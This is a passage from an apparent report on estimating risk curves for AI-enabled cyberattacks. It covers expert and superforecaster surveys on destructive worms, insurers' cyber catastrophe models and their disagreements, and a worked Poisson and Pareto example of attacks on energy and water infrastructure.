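It is also unclear what Russia gained from the leak. Halstead and Righetti think that Russia could probably already make such exploits. If so, it may have preferred to keep its own for spying, because an exploit loses most of its value once defenders have seen it. Russia gave up almost nothing by using a published one in a worm. On this reading, the leak made Russia more willing to attack but no more capable, and AI that made exploits plentiful could have the same effect.

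### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti also sort attackers by the five RAND levels. For each level they estimate *capability*, the probability that attackers at that level can make such a worm, and *willingness*, the probability that at least one of them would release it within a year if they could. The product of the two is pᵢ, the probability of an attack from level i in a given year. If the levels act independently, the probability of at least one attack is

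P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm of the year. The calculation leaves out later worms because the first one might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security, and Halstead and Righetti saw no good way to model either effect.

They publish their own median estimates alongside those of the experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Applying the formula to these medians, without AI uplift, gives the following yearly probabilities. These probabilities are approximate because the product of medians need not equal the median of the product.

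| Attackers | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hackers (OC1 and OC2) | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Teams of about ten professionals (OC3) | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State-level hackers (OC4) | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states (OC5) | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the experts' total comes from the most capable states, while most of the superforecasters' comes from professional gangs and less capable states. They disagree most about the gangs' level, OC3. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of OC3 attackers at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. The case for a low figure is that criminals want money without attention. A Ukrainian gang's worm, Conficker, infected about ten million computers in 2008, but the gang never used it for a major attack because it had become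 too conspicuous. The case for a high figure is that OC3 also includes terrorist groups, and that one reckless group out of hundreds would be enough.

The historical record does not support the experts' total of 38% a year. At that rate, a major worm should have appeared in about six of the 16 or 17 years since 2009, but both attacks came in 2017. The 4% total looks low because it implies fewer attacks than occurred, although two events are too few to rule it out.

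The formula also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Halstead and Righetti assume that all attackers at one level are equally capable. The superforecasters' medians imply a capability of 12.5% for the professional teams, which under this assumption means a 12.5% chance that all of them can carry out an attack and an 87.5% chance that none can. With a willingness of 90%, the yearly probability of an attack is either 90% or zero, and the 11% in the table is a weighted average of the two. As with Ben's trick coin, that average should change sharply after one observation. If willingness is determined independently each year, a single year without an attack would cut the 11% to about 1%.

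### What the respondents expected from AI

In the uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI systems let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Respondents had to assume that developers release the AI openly, without safeguards, so that anyone can run it.

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid those who took part about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts answered in a second wave around the turn of the year. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates, and they could not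 discuss their answers with each other.

The direct questions about total risk come from the first wave. The baseline probabilities in the first row are calculated from the reported ratios and the answers that assume uplift.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a worm attack doing $10 billion or more, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
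| Expected damage from the first major attack, baseline (90% interval) | $2.4 billion ($470 million to $12 billion) | $990 million ($110 million to $7.8 billion) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

A risk curve uses yearly frequencies, so the probabilities in the first two rows need converting. If attacks occur independently, a probability P of at least one attack in a year corresponds to a yearly frequency of −ln(1 − P). The experts' exceedance frequency at $10 billion then rises from about 0.12 to 0.53 a year, and the superforecasters' from 0.05 to 0.16. The experts' frequency shows an uplift of a little over four, compared with 3.5 for their probability. The two ratios diverge as attacks become more common because only the probability is capped at one.

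Respondents who expected a large increase pointed to how many moderately skilled hackers there are and their lack of restraint. Some expected clumsy attackers to do enormous damage by accident. Several described a dangerous period just after a new AI capability appears, before defenders have used it to fix their software.

In the model built from capability and willingness, uplift also substantially raises the expected damage from the first major worm, by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The model's 90% intervals span a factor of ten to a hundred. Its agreement with the survey is not independent confirmation, because the experts' and superforecasters' versions of the model use those groups' survey answers, and Halstead and Righetti moved several of their own capability estimates towards those answers where there was little other evidence.

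*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for a similarly direct estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill. This fivefold increase is somewhat larger than the one for worms and starts from a much lower baseline.

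### A baseline that looks too high

The last two rows of the table are harder to believe. Historical damage from large worms averages on the order of $1 billion a year, and the respondents' baseline is at least ten times that. Halstead and Righetti concluded that the baseline was implausible. They rejected the idea that many smaller worms could account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the few largest should therefore cause most of the damage.

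The method used to calculate the totals suggests another explanation. Respondents assigned a probability to each range of annual damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in that range and added the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% probability to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If damage in that range is counted as $3 trillion, it adds $3 billion a year, almost a third of the $10 billion total. If the superforecasters were right, a 16-year record would still almost certainly contain no such year, so its average would fall below the true mean.

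But damage of $1 trillion is also far above the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti consider feasible. The respondents may have thought of something that the researchers missed, or they may have been reluctant to write zero. People find it hard to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and the difference here changes the expected loss by billions of dollars. It has much less effect on the probability that damage exceeds $10 billion. For a risk curve, the ranges are more useful than the total because their probabilities can be added up like the steps of the staircase.

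### The forecasts after 2026

The respondents also predicted when AI would reach the uplift threshold. The report's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Both groups' forecasts now look too late. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, succeeded 181 times on the same flaws.

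Halstead and Righetti did not conclude that Mythos had reached the threshold. None of the exploits Anthropic had described combined all the features of an elite exploit. Anthropic's specialists had also produced them with very large computing budgets, while the threshold concerns moderately skilled people working alone. And Anthropic had given the unrestricted model only to vetted defenders. Still, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a system of that strength would reach the threshold if it were released openly and without safeguards.

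The median respondents in both groups thought that keeping the AI behind a monitored service or giving defenders four months' early access would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. The 41% and 15% estimates are for a world with neither safeguard. Respondents also expected the capability to be years away, and they may have thought less about its consequences than they would now.

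### Asking for the total or for its parts

SaferAI calculates total damage by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the success rate and the damage from each success. When the team presented this method online, one commenter argued that it would be better to describe an AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them how much annual damage they expected. The multiplication leaves out factors that could completely change the answer. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. Returns will fall as the easiest victims run out and the rest spend more on defence, and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total directly can take all this into account, even without being able to write it as a formula.

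The commenter also objected to treating agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. If experts agree about every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. A modeller who asks only about the parts replaces that disagreement with their own choice of formula, which makes the result look more certain than it should.

SaferAI's team replied that the experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. Given a broad question, two experts may picture different attacks and so give different answers, even if they agree about the world. A total also does not show which factor drives the risk, which a company must know to choose a defence. The team conceded that treating attackers and defenders as fixed was probably the biggest drawback of its models, but doubted that experts could do better by trying to account for all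 those reactions mentally.

Research on judgement gives some support both to breaking a question down and to using simple models. SaferAI's team cites a textbook on expert judgement that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. The team acknowledges that these studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. Halstead and Righetti cite more recent evidence that breaking a question down helps in some cases. They also cite forecasting research in which simple models match or outperform complicated ones, especially where data are sparse.

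The way errors multiply helps to reconcile these findings. Suppose each of the experts' estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product of four estimates is typically off by a factor of 2^√4 = 4. The product of ten is typically off by 2^√10, or about 9. If a direct guess at the total would be off by a factor of ten, breaking the question into four parts is worthwhile, but breaking it into ten gains little. If every error is in the same direction, the product of four estimates is off by a factor of 16 and the product of ten by about 1,000.

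The worm study used both methods, so it offers a rough test of them. Estimating the parts separately revealed a disagreement about professional gangs that the totals hid. It also addressed the commenter's main complaint better than SaferAI's models do, because willingness is a separate factor and respondents could allow for attackers' motives. But the formula assumes that willingness stays the same when capability changes, and Russia's behaviour in 2017 may be a counterexample. The formula also leaves out any benefit that AI brings to defenders, whereas some of the people who estimated the total did consider defenders, as their comments on the dangerous period show.

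Direct questions did not produce one clear answer either. The experts gave a 12% chance of a $10 billion attack. Combined with the researchers' damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion, that implies an expected loss of $2.4 billion. The same experts estimated $15 billion when asked about all worms together. The second question also covers smaller and later attacks, which explains part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from extreme losses that the researchers' range excludes.

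The two methods also give different baselines. Halstead and Righetti ran the model with damage between $1 billion and $150 billion. If that is a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, a little over half of major worms would do at least $10 billion in damage. That reduces the experts' 38% to about 21%, compared with the 12% they gave directly, and the superforecasters' 26% to about 14%, compared with 5%. The comparison is imperfect because the component estimates come from the second wave, which had half as many experts. But the direct answers are closer to the historical record, which supports the commenter on the level of risk.

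SaferAI's team hopes to use both methods and to correct the detailed model with the direct estimates. For the worms, the gap suggests starting with the 90% willingness that superforecasters attributed to gangs and the 35% that experts attributed to the most capable states. If either group lowered its figure after hearing the other's reasons, its model's result would move closer to its direct estimate.

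## How do insurers build loss curves for cyber catastrophes?

Insurers also break cyber losses into parts, but they combine the parts into a full loss curve instead of an average. They need the curve because one event that causes thousands of claims at once could bankrupt an insurer that is profitable in an average year. They build it with catastrophe models, which are computer simulations that the industry first applied to hurricanes and earthquakes.

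Cyber catastrophe models exclude everyday claims. Moody's, a financial data company that sells one of the leading models, distinguishes in *Multi-Client Targeted Attacks* between losses that affect one policyholder at a time, such as a house fire, and correlated losses, in which one event affects many. Past claims are a good guide to house fires and to most of the ransomware attacks on small firms that SaferAI modelled, but they are little help in estimating losses from a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

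Distance protects insurers against many natural disasters. *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2020) points out that an insurer can cover buildings in both Japan and California, confident that no single earthquake will damage them all. But companies in both places may run the same software. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) gives a recent example. Many of the world's websites use the programming language PHP, so a flaw in it could lead to claims from policyholders everywhere.

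### From an event to an insured loss

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of possible events, each with a yearly rate. An entry might be "ransomware spreads through a popular file-transfer program, 0.02 times a year". In a hurricane model the entries can be coarse, because moving a storm's landfall by a hundred yards barely changes the total loss. Moody's argues in *Cyber is uncertain, probabilistic, and chaotic* that this approach fails for cyberattacks because every piece of software creates its own risk, and that a list of fixed scenarios would need billions of entries. Yet a 2019 study by CyberCube, another modelling company, used 23 scenarios, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk*. Each scenario has to represent a huge range of events, as does each row of Kaplan and Garrick's list.

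Next, the model estimates how many insured organisations the event would reach, which modellers call its footprint. The estimate uses each policyholder's industry, size, country and, ideally, software. Information about software is scarce. Guy Carpenter, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), ran 50,000 sample policies through three models for *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) and had technical details for fewer than 10% of them. Modellers can also adjust for a company's habits. Moody's *Unraveling the complexity of cyber risk* describes including how quickly each company installs security fixes, because slower companies are more likely to still be vulnerable when malware arrives.

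The model then estimates the damage to each victim, mainly lost income and the cost of recovery, and applies the terms of the victim's policy. Suppose a company loses $400,000 of income a day for five days and spends $500,000 on recovery, a total of $2.5 million. Its policy excludes the $200,000 of income lost in the first 12 hours and pays at most $1 million. The insurer pays $1 million and the company bears the other $1.5 million. If the company had resumed work within 12 hours, the policy would have paid nothing for lost income.

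These waiting periods mattered in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. According to Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025), 90% of the systems were working again within 12 hours, roughly the waiting period in most policies. The insured loss was smaller than first feared.

### From simulated years to two curves

To turn the catalogue of events into a loss curve, a computer simulates the coming year thousands of times. Each time, it draws which events occur, using the rates in the catalogue, and calculates the insured loss from each. The simulated years are alternative versions of the same year, with the same policyholders and threats, not consecutive years. Here are five invented examples.

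| Simulated year | Insured loss from each event | Largest event | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No events | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion, $2 billion, $1 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 | $8 billion, $1 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion |

The *occurrence exceedance curve* gives, for each level of loss, the share of years in which the largest single event costs at least that much. The *aggregate exceedance curve* does the same for the year's total loss. At $3 billion, the occurrence curve is at 40%, because only years 2 and 5 contain an event that large. The aggregate curve is at 60%, because the three smaller events in year 3 add up to $5 billion. The aggregate curve is never below the occurrence curve, and the two are close where a single event accounts for most of the loss in bad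 years.

Both curves differ slightly from Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which measures the frequency of events. Seven events in the table's five years cost $1 billion or more, so the exceedance frequency is 1.4 a year. Those events fall in four of the five years, so the occurrence curve shows an 80% chance of at least one in a year. The difference becomes negligible for rare events.

Insurers need both curves because some reinsurance contracts pay when losses from a single event pass a threshold, and others pay when the year's total losses do. Koch, McCullough and Tashima (2025), in *Cyber*, report a shift towards contracts that cover single events.

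Five simulated years make a very rough curve. With 10,000, the modeller can rank the years by their largest single loss, from highest to lowest, and take the 50th value, which is the loss that 0.5% of years reach or exceed. Chance still affects this figure, since another run might produce 43 or 57 years with a loss that large. Simulating more years reduces this error but doesn't correct a wrong rate in the catalogue.

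### What "1 in 200 years" means

Insurers usually express these probabilities as return periods. The return period of a loss is one divided by the yearly probability of reaching or exceeding it. Verisk's *Modeling Insured Catastrophe Loss* (2025), for example, equates a 1% exceedance probability with a 100-year return period. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of being equalled or exceeded in the coming year.

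If a 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9% over ten years and 63% over 200 years. These chances are the same after a long quiet spell as after a recent loss, although people often take the phrase to mean that such losses come about 200 years apart. A loss could also be several times the 1-in-200-year amount, which is a threshold rather than a worst case.

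The 200 years in a 1-in-200-year loss are imagined trials, like Kaplan and Garrick's, rather than years of records. American insurers have sold cyber cover only since the mid-1990s, and conditions change quickly. Between one of its global studies and the next, Guy Carpenter raised its range for the 1-in-200-year loss from $15.6–33.4 billion to $20.1–45.6 billion. No cyber catastrophe had happened in the meantime, but insurers had sold more cover and the modelling companies had revised their models.

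### Three models, one portfolio

The higher range comes from a comparison of the three longest-established cyber models. Guy Carpenter built a portfolio to represent global cyber premiums in 2024, which it estimated at $16.6 billion, and ran the portfolio through each model. The results are insured losses from a single event.

| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
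| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

CyberCube's loss is 2.3 times Moody's at the 1-in-200-year level and 3.7 times at the 1-in-50-year level. An event of about $25 billion has a return period of 50 years in CyberCube's model, while an event of nearly the same size has a return period of 200 years in Cyence's, a fourfold difference in exceedance frequency.

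The curves also have different slopes. From the 1-in-50-year loss to the 1-in-200-year loss, the CyberCube figure less than doubles, while the Moody's figure triples. If each curve kept its slope on logarithmic axes, the two would cross at roughly the 1-in-2,000-year level, and the Moody's losses would be higher beyond that point. Insurance policy limits might flatten both curves before they cross.

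Guy Carpenter also gives the results by region. In these models the worst events hit almost every region at once, so spreading coverage across regions reduces the risk little. The 1-in-200-year losses for North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific and the rest of the world add up to $46.8 billion in CyberCube's model, only 2.6% more than its figure for the whole world. The difference is 0.3% in Cyence's model and about 15% in Moody's. If the regions had their bad years independently, the global figures would be well below the sums.

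Much of the disagreement between the models is about footprints, meaning the set of victims each event hits. Guy Carpenter found that CyberCube's model treats a catastrophic failure of a cloud provider as comparable to a catastrophic ransomware attack, while Moody's gives cloud failures the lowest losses of the three models. There is no precedent for such a cloud failure to test these estimates against. The three models are closer on data theft, which has many large past cases. The models also use regions of different sizes. Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023) reports that Moody's then used three regions for cloud outages, while Cyence used individual states and provinces in North America. A model with larger regions will tend to give an outage a different set of victims.

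In the test on 50,000 policies, the models agreed no better about the most extreme losses, even though these depend on a limited number of large companies, because the modellers had different ideas of what could cause an extreme event. They had also just revised their models in opposite directions. Guidewire removed some of the most severe events from Cyence's catalogue because it wanted every extreme event to be plausible, which lowered the model's loss estimates considerably. CyberCube decided that its largest events would affect more companies, which raised its estimates.

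It is hard to tell whether the models are converging. RMS (2019), a modelling firm now owned by Moody's, compared several models on 46 American companies and found a 4.1-fold gap at the 100-year return period. Later gaps are smaller, but they come from other portfolios and fewer models. Guy Carpenter wrote in 2023 that results were gradually converging, but in 2024 that modelled losses were "not necessarily converging". *2025 Cyber Market Unveiled* (Stromberg, 2025), written for Guidewire, one of the modelling companies, acknowledges that the insurance industry does not fully trust any cyber model.

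Most of these comparisons come from Guy Carpenter, which sells reinsurance and so has an interest in how large the losses look. However, it advises some caution about the models' worst cases, because recent events such as the CrowdStrike failure cost less than a cautious forecaster might have expected.

### How many curves are there?

Each model produces a single curve, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's format requires a family of curves. The simulated years capture aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation in losses when event rates are fixed. But the rates are largely expert judgement. A modeller who is unsure whether an event happens 0.01 or 0.03 times a year can enter 0.02 and get the same curve as a colleague who is certain of 0.02. The single curve therefore combines chance with uncertainty about the rates, as a single probability of heads did for Ann's and Ben's coins.

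The three models together give a crude family of loss curves. The frequency of events with losses above about $25 billion is roughly 0.02 a year in CyberCube's model, about 0.005 in Cyence's, and about 0.004 in Moody's if its curve continues at the same slope. An insurer that weights the three equally would get an average of just under 0.01 a year, or about one event a century. CyberCube's model contributes about two-thirds of this average, and the frequencies in the other two are about half the average or less.

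This family of curves is probably too narrow. All three companies started with data on American firms and extended their models from there, and all rely on expert opinion. Guy Carpenter compared the models and found that none dealt properly with accidents such as the CrowdStrike failure. The differences between the curves don't reflect any danger that every model omits.

More years without a major event will not settle the disagreement soon. A product director at Guidewire told Guy Carpenter that each such year "tells us something too", but it is weak evidence. The chance of a year without a $25 billion event is 98% at CyberCube's frequency and 99.5% at Cyence's. Someone who began by finding the two estimates equally credible would need about 46 such years to find Cyence's twice as credible as CyberCube's, and both models would be obsolete long before then.

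### What has AI changed?

Version 6 of CyberCube's model, released in July 2025, has a high-frequency setting that simulates a world in which attacks have become easier or attackers have become less worried about causing visible disruption. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that both may now be true. The normal and high settings give an insurer two loss curves, a step towards a family of curves. But CyberCube does not say how probable the high setting is, and it is still studying how far better defences will offset better attacks.

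The same article gives the chances of a sudden rise in the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The chance that the ratio ends a year 10 percentage points above plan is 25%. The chance is 10% for 20 points and in the low single digits for 30 points. CyberCube says the American market had a 30-point rise in 2019, when ransomware became easy to rent. Insurers saw its full extent only in the annual accounts early in 2020. Most cyber policies last a year, so a sudden change in AI could also cause losses before insurers can change their prices.

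It is less clear whether AI calls for higher event rates or for new events in the catalogue. Moody's favoured higher rates in its outlook for 2026. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports Moody's finding that AI had so far strengthened familiar attacks and cut their duration from weeks to hours. Moody's saw early signs of autonomous attacks, but did not expect fully autonomous malware that adapts itself for another three to five years. Weiss, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, advises actuaries to consider revisiting the frequencies in their catastrophe models, especially where many companies depend on one supplier such as Amazon Web Services. Ransomware shows how much frequencies and costs can change. Weiss reports that it cost insurers $500 million in 2019 and eight to twelve times as much in 2025.

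CyberCube has also since started work on new entries. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company's September 2026 framework describes six families of AI events, including losses that involve no attacker. The framework leaves each insurer to work out which of its policies would pay.

### Insured loss and total loss

Even an accurate insurance curve would leave out uninsured losses. Moody's estimates in *Risk isn't the opponent, it's the opportunity* that 80% of economic losses from cyber events are uninsured. If that share applied to the 1-in-200-year event, an insured loss of $20 billion to $46 billion would mean a total economic loss of $100 billion to $230 billion.

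Estimates of total losses can be far higher than those of insured losses. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated how a hypothetical attack on a major payments system would affect the GDP of 107 countries at three levels of severity. Their headline estimate was a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, 77 times CyberCube's 1-in-200-year insured loss. Lloyd's expected insurance to cover only a small portion, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023).

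The researchers gave this scenario a chance of about 3.3%, or 1 in 30 years, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. That is hard to believe as a yearly frequency, because it would add $117 billion to the expected annual loss. This is nearly eight times what Halstead and Righetti's experts expected from all destructive worms before any uplift from AI, and Halstead and Righetti thought even that too high. The figures are not fully comparable, since lost GDP is a broader measure than direct damage. Still, the British government has judged a catastrophic cyberattack on the financial system unlikely, and Lloyd's acknowledges in *Economic impact* that there are few precedents or public databases to draw on. The scenario also provides only one point on a risk curve, which would need frequencies for other levels of damage,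 such as an attack that does a tenth as much.

The insured share of losses varies between events, so multiplying the insurers' curve by five would not reliably give the total loss from infrastructure failures. In 2025 Guy Carpenter described a single American loss of $9.9 billion as 2.5 to 3 times NotPetya's insured loss in present-day terms. This puts NotPetya's insured loss at $3.3 billion to $4 billion, perhaps a third of the total damage. The insured share would probably be much smaller for a long failure of critical infrastructure. Guy Carpenter thinks an attack that caused one would likely need a government's support, and notes that insurers use exclusions to limit what they would pay for it. Insurers could therefore lose less from a grid failure than from a severe ransomware outbreak that did much less damage.

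## How is the curve built before AI is added?

Insurers' curves leave out most of the cost of a long failure of power, water or fuel supplies, so an analyst who wants a risk curve for such failures has to build it from the record of attacks. The running example covers disruptive cyberattacks on energy, water and fuel systems in an invented region, before attackers get any useful help from AI. Its numbers are illustrative. In the region's invented history, four attacks in 20 years each did at least $100 million of damage.

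### What to count

The count depends on what the analyst treats as one event. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a coordinated attack in July 2026 that led some American utilities to issue boil-water notices and run their plants by hand. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 100 water systems that hackers targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Suppose 100 utilities lost $2 million each. Counting each utility separately gives 100 events, all far below the threshold, and leaves the curve unchanged, while counting the whole campaign gives one event of $200 million.

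The example counts campaigns, so all the damage from one attacker's operation belongs to one event. This makes it more reasonable to treat events as independent, as the frequency model requires. The drawback is that investigators must work out which attacks belong to the same campaign, and in July they were unsure who was responsible.

Damage is the total economic loss in the region, insured or not, in dollars at constant prices. Murray and colleagues also count only dollars, for simplicity, although they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. A separate curve for deaths would avoid pricing them. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the American electricity industry's security centre, recommends measuring a power cut by its scale, such as the number of customers affected, and by the time to full restoration. Utilities can measure both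 directly, whereas a dollar total requires assumptions about what an hour without power costs. But blackouts and fuel shortages can only be plotted on the same axis in a common unit such as dollars.

The $100 million threshold is a compromise. A lower one would capture more events and so give a steadier estimate of their frequency, but small attacks often go unreported and may follow a different pattern from large ones. A threshold of $1 billion, as in California's law, might leave no events to count. The choice of region is also a compromise, since a larger region has more attacks but combines countries with very different enemies, and Ukraine's record is a poor guide to the risk in Portugal. The 20 years run to the end of 2023, before attackers had much help from AI.

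### The frequency

The simplest model of how often attacks happen is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate, λ. The probability of n events in T years is

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

Bayes' theorem then converts the four recorded events into a probability for every possible value of λ. The analyst needs a starting distribution, or prior. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. It comes from a rule that leads to the same answer whether the analyst works with the rate or with the average gap between events. Multiplying this prior by the probability of four events in 20 years, and leaving out constants, gives

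λ^(−0.5) × λ⁴ e^(−20λ) = λ^3.5 e^(−20λ)

This is a gamma distribution with shape 4.5 and rate 20, or Gamma(4.5, 20). Its mean is 4.5/20 = 0.225 events a year, and its 90% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.42, or from one event every 12 years to one every two and a half. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an event to the count. A flat prior, which gives all rates equal weight, would add a whole event and raise the mean to 0.25, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

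### The severity

For the damage, the example uses a Pareto distribution, a standard model for large losses. It gives the share of events above the threshold that do damage of x or more:

P(damage ≥ x) = (x / $100 million)^(−α)

Here α is the tail index, and a lower α means extreme losses are more common. When α is 1.2, events that do at least ten times as much damage are about 16 times rarer. The median event does $178 million of damage, but a few enormous losses raise the mean to $600 million, which is α/(α − 1) times the threshold.

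Multiplying the mean frequency by this share gives the risk curve:

exceedance frequency = 0.225 × (x / $100 million)^(−1.2)

| Damage of at least | Share of events | Frequency per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 0.225 | 4 years |
| $1 billion | 6.3% | 0.0142 | 70 years |
| $10 billion | 0.4% | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |

The expected annual loss is 0.225 × $600 million = $135 million. Uncertainty about the rate moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, giving a 90% interval of 0.005 to 0.027 for the annual frequency at $1 billion. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so unlike Kaplan and Garrick's curves, it doesn't turn steeply downward near the largest possible damage.

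### The real record

Real attacks on infrastructure have mostly been cheaper than those in the example. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to up to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* calls this the first confirmed cyber operation to take down energy infrastructure. The outage would have had to cost about $440 per customer to reach a total of $100 million. A year later, more than 100,000 people near Kyiv lost power when a substation went offline for about 75 minutes around midnight, according to CyberScoop's *A blackout in Ukraine is probably a bigger deal than you think*. The grid company thought a cyberattack was the likely cause. That outage would have had to cost about $1,000 per person to reach the same total.

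Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, is a harder case. In May 2021 criminals broke in with a stolen password, and the pipeline stopped for six days. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and the US government recovered $2.3 million of it. CCDCOE's *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack (2021)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, reports that the company expected to spend tens of millions of dollars restoring its systems. A month after the attack, the chief executive told Congress that the company had not yet worked out the full cost, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Colonial Pipeline CEO over ransomware payment* (2021).

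The economists Tsvetanov and Slaria compared daily petrol prices across cities and found that the shutdown raised the average price in affected areas by 4 cents a gallon, less than early reports suggested, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). The pipeline can carry 3 million barrels a day, or 126 million gallons, so an extra 4 cents a gallon is about $5 million a day and would take 20 days to reach $100 million. The price increase outlasted the shutdown, but most of the money went from drivers to fuel sellers, so much of it is not a loss to the region as a whole. Whether Colonial Pipeline passes the threshold depends on how the analyst treats such transfers.

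Later attacks reached more places but still did limited damage. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat.

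In the United States, Iran-linked hackers have been attacking programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing. It mentions financial losses in a few cases but gives no amounts. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) found only limited disruption from the summer's attacks, such as changes in water pressure in some towns. It also cites a newspaper report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, which did not affect the wider power supply.

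Of these cases, only Colonial Pipeline comes near $100 million on the published figures. NotPetya cost far more, but mostly to companies in other industries. Four such events in 20 years is therefore a pessimistic assumption for most regions. A region with one event would have a mean rate of 1.5/20 = 0.075 a year, a third of the example's, and every frequency on its curve would be a third as high. A region with none would have a mean of 0.025, with a 90% interval from almost zero to about 0.1, so 20 years without such an attack doesn't rule out a rate of one a decade.

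### Missing events and near misses

Public records of attacks are incomplete and slow to be updated. The attackers in the Polish incident also hit a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, and shut down its steam turbine. The public learned of this more than seven months later, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Investigators took over three months to discover that the attackers came in through a private mobile network whose settings let all devices on it communicate with each other. Surveys found the same settings at many other Polish organisations.

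The frequency model can allow for missing events. If only 80% of the attacks above the threshold are recorded, the 20 years contain as much information as 16 fully recorded years, and the mean rate rises from 0.225 to 4.5/16 = 0.28. At $100 million the correction may be small because an attack that costly is hard to hide. An attack is more likely to be missed because nobody adds up the cost or because an operator mistakes it for an equipment fault. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a model against past attacks even when records exist.

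Under-reporting can also distort the slope. If smaller attacks are more likely to go unrecorded, large ones make up too much of the record, and a Pareto distribution fitted to it will have too low a tail index. The resulting curve understates how often ordinary attacks happen and overstates the share that become disasters.

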